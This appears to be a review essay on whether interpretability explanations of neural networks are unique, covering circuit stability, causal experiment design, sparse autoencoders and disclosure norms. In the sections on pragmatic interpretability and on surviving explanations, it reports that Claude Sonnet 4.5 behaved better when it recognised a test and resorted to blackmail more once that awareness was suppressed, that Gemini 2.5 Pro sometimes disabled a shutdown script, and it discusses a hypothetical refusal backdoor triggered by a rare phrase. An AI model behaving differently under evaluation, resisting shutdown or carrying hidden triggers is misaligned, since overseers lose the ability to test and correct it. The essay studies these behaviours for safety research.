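Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for repeats by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. The average score was 0.43 among the networks that sort and 0.01 between those and the networks that count. The method therefore detected a broad similarity among the sorting programs and separated them from the counting programs.

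They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit and Pythia models share a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If two models share an interpretation, researchers could study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the test with known programs. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, so their activations might be similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also needs a circuit for each network to determine which components it can safely alter. If several circuits pass, the score could depend on which one is used.

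The same test can compare two tasks in one network. In GPT-2, predicting the next token scored 0.48 on average against identifying parts of speech. The score was significantly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

### Sampling error

Researchers usually find circuits from a limited set of prompts, so a different set might have given a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this effect on three tasks (indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and greater-than) in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They made 100 new datasets by *bootstrapping* (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and reran the search on each. They also tried new datasets of the same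 kind and paraphrased prompts.

In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Error is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full network give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

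An overlap of 0.561 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Bootstrapping may have the largest effect because a bootstrapped dataset typically contains only about 63% of the original prompts. The paraphrasing figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

They also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. For Llama's instruction-tuned version on the greater-than task, one circuit had 10 connections and another had 28. The two shared only three connections but had similar errors, 20% and 19%. On indirect objects, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but every circuit had an error of at least 69%. None of those circuits would pass a reasonable test, so their differences don't show that several good explanations exist. It therefore helps to set an error tolerance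 before comparing circuits.

Some of the variation comes from differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

More data would reduce this kind of instability, but it wouldn't show that the resulting circuit is the only one. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the search keeps whichever has the larger average in the sample. If the effects vary independently, the search will keep the weaker connection about 39% of the time with 100 prompts, but only about 0.2% of the time with 10,000. The result is then almost perfectly stable, even though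 a circuit with the other connection might do the task just as well.

Méloux and colleagues likewise say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrapped datasets is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative.

Negative results need a margin of error as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that circuits for rare and common words were specialised. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a much smaller one. A perfect test result also needs a margin of error. The fly circuit passed in all 32 of the simulations that Mahdavi and colleagues held back for testing, but a circuit that fails 9% of the time would do that about one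 time in 20.

### Certified stability

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run a circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is included in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of runs, and excluded if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice leaves the component out. The calculation accounts for the limited number of runs at 99.9% confidence.

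In their main experiments on images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Changing one example can affect only the runs that keep it, which are 40% of the total. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will therefore still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two changes, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the majority could disappear. In general, the guarantee covers

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

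changes, rounded down, which is one change for these settings. Keeping τ at 0.95 and deleting 99% of the examples would raise r to 59, the largest value they report, but the search then needs a big enough dataset to work with the remaining 1%.

The certified circuit itself can change after r or fewer changes to the dataset, although Anani and colleagues state the stronger guarantee that it stays the same. Suppose a search keeps a certain connection unless its sample of the dataset includes one unusual prompt. Without that prompt in the dataset, the connection appears in every run. If we add the prompt and 40% of runs sample it, the connection appears in only 60% of runs. That is still a majority, but it is below the required 95%, so the method abstains and the circuit changes.

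On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best certified circuits for image classes kept 34% of a network's components and were 95% accurate, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. However, each circuit was scored only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult images, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits can't be reproducing what the network does on those images.

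A certificate also does not show that a circuit is unique. A search that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable, even if other circuits worked equally well. On the task of identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the best ordinary circuit has 30% of the network's connections and the best certified one has 12.9%, and both get every answer right.

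## Which experiments and assumptions narrow the range of explanations?

When several explanations pass the same tests, a researcher can run a new experiment for which the explanations predict different results, or adopt an assumption that rules some of them out. Researchers in causal inference have worked out which experiments distinguish between which explanations when the explanations are causal graphs.

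### How an intervention splits an equivalence class

Suppose that people who exercise more also sleep better, and that nothing else affects both. Exercise may improve sleep, or better sleep may make people more willing to exercise. We can't tell which from records of how much people exercise and how well they sleep. But if researchers randomly assign how much each person exercises, sleep will change with exercise only if exercise affects sleep.

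*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) uses a two-variable case like this one to show how the equivalence classes depend on the evidence. The possible graphs are no arrow, exercise → sleep, and sleep → exercise.

| Evidence | Graphs that remain tied |
|---|---|
| Records only | Exercise → sleep; sleep → exercise |
| Records and an experiment on exercise | None |
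| An experiment on exercise only | No arrow; sleep → exercise |
| One experiment on exercise and one on sleep | None |

The third row shows that records are still needed alongside an experiment. The experiment overrides whatever normally determines how much people exercise, so it can't reveal whether sleep was one of the causes. Hauser and Bühlmann proved that interventions split the observational classes without merging any of them, provided that the evidence includes, for each variable, some data in which that variable was not intervened on.

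In larger graphs, the choice of experiment matters more. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit the same records. To see what an experiment adds, we delete the arrows into the variable it sets and compare the links that remain. Setting B leaves only the link between B and C in the first graph, only the link between A and B in the second, and both links in the third, so this experiment distinguishes all three graphs. Setting A distinguishes the first graph from the other two but can't distinguish those two from each other.

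These theorems assume that every combination of values can occur, which isn't true of a network's activations. Researchers can also inspect a network's connections directly. But an intervention similarly distinguishes between two explanations of a network if they predict different outputs when it is applied.

### Eliminating explanations one by one

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure called *interventional separation selection*. It starts with every candidate explanation that fits the observations and then repeats four steps:

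1. Look for an intervention, within a cost limit, on which at least two surviving candidates predict different results. If there are several, normally take the cheapest.
2. Run it on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Stop when no permitted intervention within the limit separates any of the survivors.

They tested it on networks that look at three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that determines which of the other two the network should use. If the pointer is small (below 5), the network should use the left digit, and if it is large, the right one. The answer is yes if the chosen digit is large. In the simpler of two versions, each digit is red or green, and in all the images they observe, large digits are red and small ones are green.

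These images can't show whether the network treats a digit as large when it is large, when it is red, only when it is both, or when it is either. With four possibilities for each of the three digits, there are 64 candidate explanations.

Suppose the pointer and the right digit are large, the left digit is small, and the network uses only colour. The procedure could then run as follows, with each changed property counted as 1.

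| Edit to the image | Cost | Network's answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | 64 |
| Make the right digit green | 1 | No | 32 |
| Replace the right digit with a small red one | 1 | Yes | 16 |
| Make the pointer green | 1 | No | 8 |
| Replace the pointer with a small red one | 1 | Yes | 4 |
| Make the pointer green and the left digit red | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Make the pointer green and replace the left digit with a large green one | 2 | No | 1 |

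Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 candidates, so no method could guarantee finishing with fewer than six. With a cost limit of 2, Khanzadeh and colleagues never needed more than six edits.

If the true explanation is among the initial candidates, every candidate that survives the procedure is guaranteed to predict the network's response correctly for every permitted intervention within the resource limit. The true explanation never makes a wrong prediction, so the procedure never discards it. When the procedure stops, all the survivors agree with one another on these interventions, so they all match the true explanation's predictions.

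The certificate can be issued while several candidates remain. With a cost limit of 1, the procedure would stop after the fourth edit in the table, with four candidates left. They differ in how they say the network treats the left digit, but no single change to the image makes that difference affect the answer. The certificate covers only changes to this image, so another image needs its own.

### The coloured-digit experiment

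In the main experiment, a digit can have any hue from green to red, but in ordinary images large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained standard image networks on up to 60,000 of these ordinary images, and the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. They then edited single digits, either changing the hue or swapping in a digit of the other size. The networks' answers disagreed with the correct, size-based labels on 26% of the edited images.

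The networks disagreed with labels based on size almost exactly as often as labels based on hue did, so they had evidently learned to use hue. More data of the same kind didn't help, since the networks disagreed with the size labels 26.4% of the time after training on 300 images and 26.5% after 60,000.

The researchers ran their procedure on 15 other networks, designed so that each digit passes through a single unit whose activation represents it. The candidates were all the ways this activation could depend on size and hue that fitted 3,000 observed images. Each edit was measured by how much it changed the hue, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5 on this change, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify that every remaining candidate predicted the network's output probability to within 0.05. Choosing interventions at random, with the same stopping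 rule, required more than eight times as much total change in hue.

The true explanation was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate issued for those images was correct across 1,728 runs. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks that none of the candidates described correctly. Each has a unit that represents the pointer digit, but a separate pathway selects which of the other digits to use. All the candidates predict that changing the unit's activation can change the answer, but in these networks it has no effect. When the permitted interventions included setting this activation, with a cost limit of 1, 97% of runs ended with a wrong certificate. The procedure doesn't detect the mistake because it runs only interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, and here they all make the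 same wrong prediction.

Running up to 20 extra, randomly chosen interventions to catch such mistakes exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. If a certificate is wrong on about 5% of the permitted interventions, 20 random checks will find an error about 64% of the time, and about 60 checks will find one 95% of the time. Random testing from the start is inefficient when the candidates include the true one, but in these three networks it ruled out every candidate in 97% of runs.

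When only the image could be edited, all the certificates for these networks were correct. The surviving candidates correctly described how the networks responded to images but were wrong about the unit inside. A certificate therefore supports claims about a network's internals only if the permitted interventions include changes to those internals.

Nobody has yet applied the procedure to a language model. Researchers would first have to find which activations represent each variable. They could also rarely be confident that their candidate explanations included the correct one, so they would need to use many of their runs for random checks, even though these seldom distinguish between the candidates.

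### Testing the rest of the network

The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?" compares the circuits in an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* describes several circuits that give the right answer for all four inputs. Circuits 34 and 44, two of the best, also matched the full network about equally well on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range.

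*Poking and Editing the Circuits* tested candidate circuits by changing the activations of individual neurons. With normal values, circuit 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better than circuit 44. Extreme values were less useful for telling the candidates apart. Most candidates passed when the changed neurons were inside the circuit, probably because neurons' outputs level off at extreme values, and all of them failed when the changed neurons were outside it.

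*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* separated candidate circuits most clearly by transplanting activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Several circuits tied with perfect scores for both sufficiency (tested by denoising the circuit) and necessity (tested by noising it). The next tests transplanted everything outside the circuit. If a circuit is a good explanation, corrupting the rest of the network should not destroy the answer, and restoring only the rest should not bring it back. Only Circuit 34 scored highest on both of these tests.

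These tests can give different results from the first two if the transplanted activations stay fixed while the network recomputes the others. For example, we can combine a clean circuit with a corrupted network by transplanting either the circuit or everything else. The circuit's later neurons keep their clean values if we transplant the circuit, but corrupted neurons can influence them if we transplant everything else. This is probably why the new tests were more sensitive.

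Versions of circuit 34 that differed only in their connections stayed tied, so the post suggests examining the weights instead of the activations. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes a way to do this by splitting a language model's weights into simple parts. The method looks for a split that preserves the model's behaviour when many of the parts are ablated, even if an adversary chooses the ablations to do as much damage as possible. Fewer explanations should survive these ablations than random ones.

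The number of equivalent circuits also depends on the network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that among small networks trained on Boolean tasks, those with wider hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits, which fits the earlier finding that networks trained on several tasks have fewer explanations for each.

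### Experiments and assumptions together

When researchers can't run every experiment, they need to know in advance how much each one would narrow the range. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, judge an experiment by the widest range that any of its possible results could leave. They treat assumptions the same way, because assumptions, like experimental results, limit which causal models are possible.

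We can read their main example as asking what share of patients a drug helps. In the example, 20% of patients take the drug and recover, 10% take it and do not recover, 30% recover without it, and 40% neither take it nor recover. The table's middle column gives their results. The last column gives the results we can work out from the same figures if we also assume that the drug harms nobody.

| Experiment | Widest remaining range | If the drug harms nobody |
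|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Give everyone the drug | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Give nobody the drug | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0 |

The assumption doesn't narrow the range by itself, but together with both experiments it identifies the share exactly. It also makes giving everyone the drug the better experiment to run first, when otherwise the two would be equally good. Researchers therefore can't judge an assumption or an experiment in isolation.

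### What four common assumptions buy

Interpretability researchers often rely on four assumptions to choose between explanations that fit the same evidence.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Can researchers test it? | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity: few features are active at once | Dictionaries that need many features per input | Partly, on a trained dictionary | Learned features mix several real ones |
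| Linearity: each concept has its own direction | Curved and other complicated encodings | Partly, with new inputs and intermediate values | One concept may look like several |
| Independent variation: concepts sometimes change separately | Explanations that confuse two concepts | Yes, for concepts they can label | The confusion remains, however much data they collect |
| Minimality: the smallest explanation is the right one | Explanations with unnecessary parts | Yes, by intervening on what it leaves out | The explanation omits parts that the network uses |

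Sparsity guarantees that each activation vector has only one description if the dictionary's *spark*, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, is greater than 2m, where m is the most directions a description can use. If a vector had two different descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m. But computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, so it is impractical for large dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues check a related condition only for the combinations of features that occur in the data, which is easy to do on a trained autoencoder.

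Even if the features are sparse, the researcher has to choose how many can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. Sparse autoencoders recovered the true directions when they used 11 features per input, but learned mixtures of features that tended to occur together when they used only five.

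With both limited to five features, the mixtures had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. In a smaller example, an autoencoder that started with the true dictionary moved away from it during training, and more data wouldn't help here.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest setting the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder to the value that makes its dictionary's directions overlap least. This method gave the right number on artificial data. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, its result also matched the number at which a few features best detected known concepts. They conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use allow too few active features.

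Assuming that a network represents variables linearly restricts the possible alignment maps, and without some restriction almost any algorithm can be aligned with a network. But the assumption can be false. For example, a network might store the time of day as a point on a circle, with one full turn every 24 hours. Nelson and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. An autoencoder might therefore find separate features for morning, afternoon, evening and night, and find the same four in every run, even though the network stores a single angle. Researchers could test for this by setting the activations to the midpoint between those for 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. If time were stored along a line, the network's output should match its output for noon. On a circle, the midpoint is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any time.

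The coloured digits show how independent variation helps. Giving one digit in ten a random hue during training changed what the standard image networks learned, and their disagreement with the size-based labels on edited images fell from 26% to about 3%. Variation can also help researchers study a network that is already trained. In the red and green version, if 1% of digits have the wrong colour, every combination of size and colour appears within 3,000 images. Researchers who also record the network's internal response to each digit can distinguish the 64 candidates without editing any images.

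Varying the inputs narrows the range of explanations only if the inputs differ in the concepts that the explanations confuse. Venkatesh and Kurapath used several types of prompt, but most of the steering vectors they compared still had similar effects on the trait they measured. Pairs of texts in which concepts change separately are more useful, and the guarantees for sparse shift autoencoders depend on them. But researchers can check for missing combinations of concepts only among those they have thought to label.

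Minimality does guarantee a unique explanation in some networks with no redundant parts. *On the Equivalence of Two-Layered Perceptrons with Binary Neurons* proves this for networks with one hidden layer if the hidden neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent and every neuron depends on all of its inputs. Two such networks that compute the same function must have the same number of hidden neurons, and their neurons must match apart from symmetries such as reordering.

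Circuit researchers, however, usually look for small circuits inside networks with many redundant components, where the smallest circuit may not be unique. In the XOR network from the blog posts, two different circuits had perfect accuracy and the same number of connections. The smallest circuit may also work differently from the full network. The three-connection circuit that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small relies on a head that normally pushes the output towards the wrong name. A minimal circuit might also leave out the backup name movers, because the behaviour doesn't depend on them while the main name movers are intact. Someone who relied on that circuit would overestimate the damage from ablating the main name movers.

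## Does uniqueness matter, and should papers state their assumptions?

Several explanations of a network may remain even after researchers run new experiments and adopt extra assumptions. Some researchers don't see this as a problem. On the *pragmatic* view, an explanation is good enough if it helps with a chosen task, even if others would help as much.

### Judging explanations by their use

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind took this position in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are problems in today's models whose solutions should help make future models safe. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

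The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test.

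The team contrasts this with its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them sparser and more accurate, but learned more from testing whether classifiers built on a few autoencoder features coped better with unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected an improvement and mostly did not find one.

Pragmatists can also question the evidence that explanations are not unique. Most of it comes from toy networks and GPT-2 small. The team thinks these differ so much from the most advanced models that a result may reflect a quirk of the small network.

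But the Sonnet example also shows why the choice between candidates can matter. According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it more likely to resort to blackmail. These vectors suppressed mentions of the test as well as the one that did increase blackmail, but using them would lead to a different conclusion about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The 8% figure therefore probably depends on the choice of vector, and a range across all the vectors that suppress those mentions would be more informative. The team also acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test or is a side effect of the steering.

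### Does success carry over?

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, discusses an example from medical history, the theory that bad air, or miasma, caused epidemics. The theory led to sanitary reforms, which often improved people's health. Germ theory also implies that removing sewage prevents disease, so the success of the reforms could not show which theory was right. The theories make different predictions about a contaminated well whose water looks and smells clean. Researchers eventually distinguished between them with new evidence, such as comparisons of cholera among people with different water supplies.

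Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the failed autoencoder classifiers. They say that thinking about identifiability makes such a failure predictable, because the training data did not determine which features would work elsewhere. This claim is too strong, since the theory showed only that the classifiers might fail, and researchers learned that they did by testing them.

A method can also keep working on new data when nobody can explain why it works. If a classifier is right on 99% of a large random sample of a company's traffic, it will be right on about 99% of that traffic, whatever it detects. Joshi and colleagues' argument applies when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, as they usually do in safety research, where the goal is often to prepare for models that don't exist yet.

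The two sides are closer than they seem. Google DeepMind warns in its post that a lie detector might do perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. The team has also run experiments of the kind that Joshi and colleagues want. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This might have been a sign of self-preservation or of confusion over conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The two explanations predicted different results for this change, so the researchers could test them without looking inside the network.

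### Two formulations of mechanics

Some philosophers of science defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that the world is too complex for any single explanation to cover. Méloux and colleagues, who counted the explanations of tiny XOR networks, cite classical mechanics as an example of incompatible theories coexisting. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

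Consider an object of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and with velocity v. The Lagrangian formulation starts from

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and finds the path for which the total of L over time doesn't respond to small changes in the path. The Hamiltonian formulation replaces velocity with momentum, p = mv, and starts from

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

It then gives two equations, dx/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −kx. Both formulations imply that the object's acceleration is −kx/m, or (F − kx)/m if somebody pushes it with a force F. Their predictions match even for pushes that nobody has tried, because we can derive either from the other.

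The refund and split accounts of the rice network are related in the same way, so a pluralist can accept both.

The analogy fails for many of the explanations of the XOR networks. For example, the two readings of a circuit compared earlier predict different results if we change one neuron and leave another alone. They can't both be right about this experiment, so we could accept both only until someone ran it.

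Méloux and colleagues also suggest that clarifying the goal of an explanation resolves the dispute over the "illusion" in subspace patching, because an explanation can be useful for prediction and control even if it misdescribes the normal mechanism. This is a good defence of subspace patching as a tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the MLP normally carries the information.

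### When a whole equivalence class is enough

Researchers don't need to single out one explanation if all the surviving ones agree about the question at hand.

For example, suppose two explanations of a language model's refusals have passed every test. According to the first, the model refuses all harmful requests. According to the second, it refuses them unless they contain a certain rare phrase, which has never appeared in a test.

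| Use | What the surviving explanations must agree on | Are A and B interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary behaviour | Outputs for the kinds of input that people normally send | Yes, while the phrase stays rare |
| Editing the model | The effects of the edit, including side effects | Only for requests without the phrase |
| Monitoring | Which cases should raise an alarm, including rare ones | No, because only B gives a reason to watch for the phrase |
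| Assurance of safety | Whether the harmful behaviour can occur at all | No |

Editing often requires less understanding than the other uses because researchers can make the edit and measure what happens. But they still have to choose which effects to measure, and Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stopped working when somebody paraphrased the question.

Monitoring is more demanding, since steering vectors with identical effects can give different results when used as detectors. A detector also has to work on the unusual cases that are most likely to be missing from the test data.

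Assurance is the hardest case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an "ambitious" school of interpretability, whose members argue that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems because it can't rule out hidden failures. In principle, full understanding is more than assurance requires. It would be enough to show that the dangerous behaviour is impossible under every explanation that fits the evidence, without knowing which explanation is correct. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model.

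### A proposal for disclosure

If the value of an explanation depends on which alternatives remain, readers need to know what the researchers assumed in order to exclude the others. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose five requirements for authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
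2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it.
3. List the identifying assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They want conferences to add these requirements to their submission checklists. Authors could use any causal framework, and papers that make no causal claims would be exempt. They mainly object that researchers report a good test score as though it established the mechanism. The table gives the assumptions they list for four common methods and explains why the usual evidence doesn't test them.

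| Method | Assumptions | Why the usual evidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit contains every causal pathway; patching activates no dormant ones; the score captures the behaviour | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the network's own features; each feature is indivisible and has one meaning; no relevant feature is missing | Steering shows that a feature has an effect, not that the dictionary is the right one |
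| Causal abstraction | The algorithm and the network still correspond under intervention; the search found a genuine alignment | A flexible search can produce a high accuracy by accident |
| Probing with ablation | The concept occupies a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread more widely |

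The list is useful, but which assumptions a researcher needs depends more on the claim than on the method. If the claim is only that replacing a head's output lowers the score by a certain amount on certain prompts, the researcher can measure this directly, and it remains true whether or not other pathways exist. Claiming that the head produces the behaviour in normal operation requires the assumption about dormant pathways. Only the still stronger claim that nothing else contributes requires the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway. If authors copied all three assumptions into every patching paper, readers would learn little about what a particular conclusion depends on.

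Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections could become a formality. They suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. This is sensible but may be hard to enforce.

### How often do papers overclaim?

To support their proposal, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three separated them only partly. The two that clearly separated them were both written to expose problems with existing methods.

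Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so we can't infer from the results how common the practice is. Even in a random sample of ten papers, finding no such section would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

In their second audit, two people independently checked 30 papers, and again neither found one with a dedicated section on assumptions. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds almost nothing to the first audit.

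The two people also often disagreed about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same label in 57% of cases, compared with about 42% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that authors don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the labelling instructions were unclear or that abstracts contained too little information.

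Lin and Liu found that either 19 or 26 of 30 papers relied on a test score in place of an identifying assumption, depending on how disagreements were resolved. By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on the failures of patching had made researchers who use it more careful.

Joshi and colleagues did a larger count, covering 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method can support with the level that the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used stronger wording than the method supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

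A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main labelling under human oversight, and six other models repeated it with moderate agreement. The labelling was strict, in that it treated verbs like "encodes" as counterfactual claims, even though many researchers use them loosely, and ignored qualifications elsewhere in the paper. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They stress that the count measures how readers could misunderstand the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

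The hierarchy may also be the wrong way to grade many of these claims. Joshi and colleagues classify patching as interventional evidence and the phrase "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim. But running the same prompt with and without a patch does reveal a counterfactual. It can't show that no other circuit would suffice, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this is a separate problem from being on the wrong level of the hierarchy. Their count is therefore better evidence that researchers use strong language than of which evidence those researchers lack.

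### Lessons from other fields

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the false positives that this produces by chance.

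They then replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They recommend comparing any finding with the same analysis on a randomised network, though they call this a very low bar.

The salmon result was a statistical accident, but the probe may have found something real, because even a random network can pass on information about the words it receives. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network had *learned* to represent sentiment. A randomised control guards against that mistake, but it can't show which of two explanations is right if both outperform the control.

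Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues combine the two sides of the debate over uniqueness. They agree with the pragmatists that explanations are tools for prediction and control, but they regard non-identifiability as the main reason so many explanations fail to generalise. They admit that identifiability will remain only an analogy in this field until researchers turn their questions into precise statistical problems.

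Lin and Liu treat economics as an example to follow. They say that economists still argue about identification, but that the field now expects anyone who makes a causal claim to state the assumptions behind it.

The history of economics only partly supports disclosure as a remedy. Economists had a formal theory of identification by 1950, but in 1983 Edward Leamer still complained that they tried many versions of an equation, reported the ones they liked, and didn't believe one another's results. He showed that the same data could suggest that executions deter murder or that they don't, depending on which variables the analyst thought important. He urged economists to report how their conclusions changed with their assumptions. In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become much more credible since Leamer's complaint. They attributed this mostly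 to better research designs, such as randomised trials and natural experiments, rather than to the sensitivity analysis Leamer had recommended.

The two influences are hard to separate because a good design also makes the remaining assumptions easier to state and criticise. But if Angrist and Pischke are right, interpretability researchers should expect more from better experiments than from adding a section on assumptions to each paper. They are well placed to run such experiments because they can check, for example, whether a patch activates a component that is normally inactive, whereas an economist often can't test whether rainfall affects demand.

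### Many explanations, one story

McCormick worries that scientists who use language models to explain observational data will find it harder to notice when several explanations remain possible. When asked for a mechanism, a language model tends to give one fluent account, even when the data fit several that contradict each other. McCormick calls this *narrative collapse*. Scientists do it too, but language models make it quick and easy to do on a large scale.

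McCormick also proves that eloquence can't solve the problem. Suppose two mechanisms generate exactly the same data but give different answers to a question. If a method uses only the data, the probability that it gives a particular answer doesn't depend on which mechanism is real. The probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is a half or less. If that answer is the true one, the method will be wrong at least half the time.

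In the second generation of one of Mendel's pea crosses, for example, the four combinations of shape and colour appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's laws predict this, but so does a rule that each plant shows the dominant form of each trait with a probability of three quarters, regardless of its parents. Nobody could tell the two apart from the pooled counts. But if we cross the first generation with plants that have both recessive traits, Mendel's laws predict equal numbers of all four combinations, while the other rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

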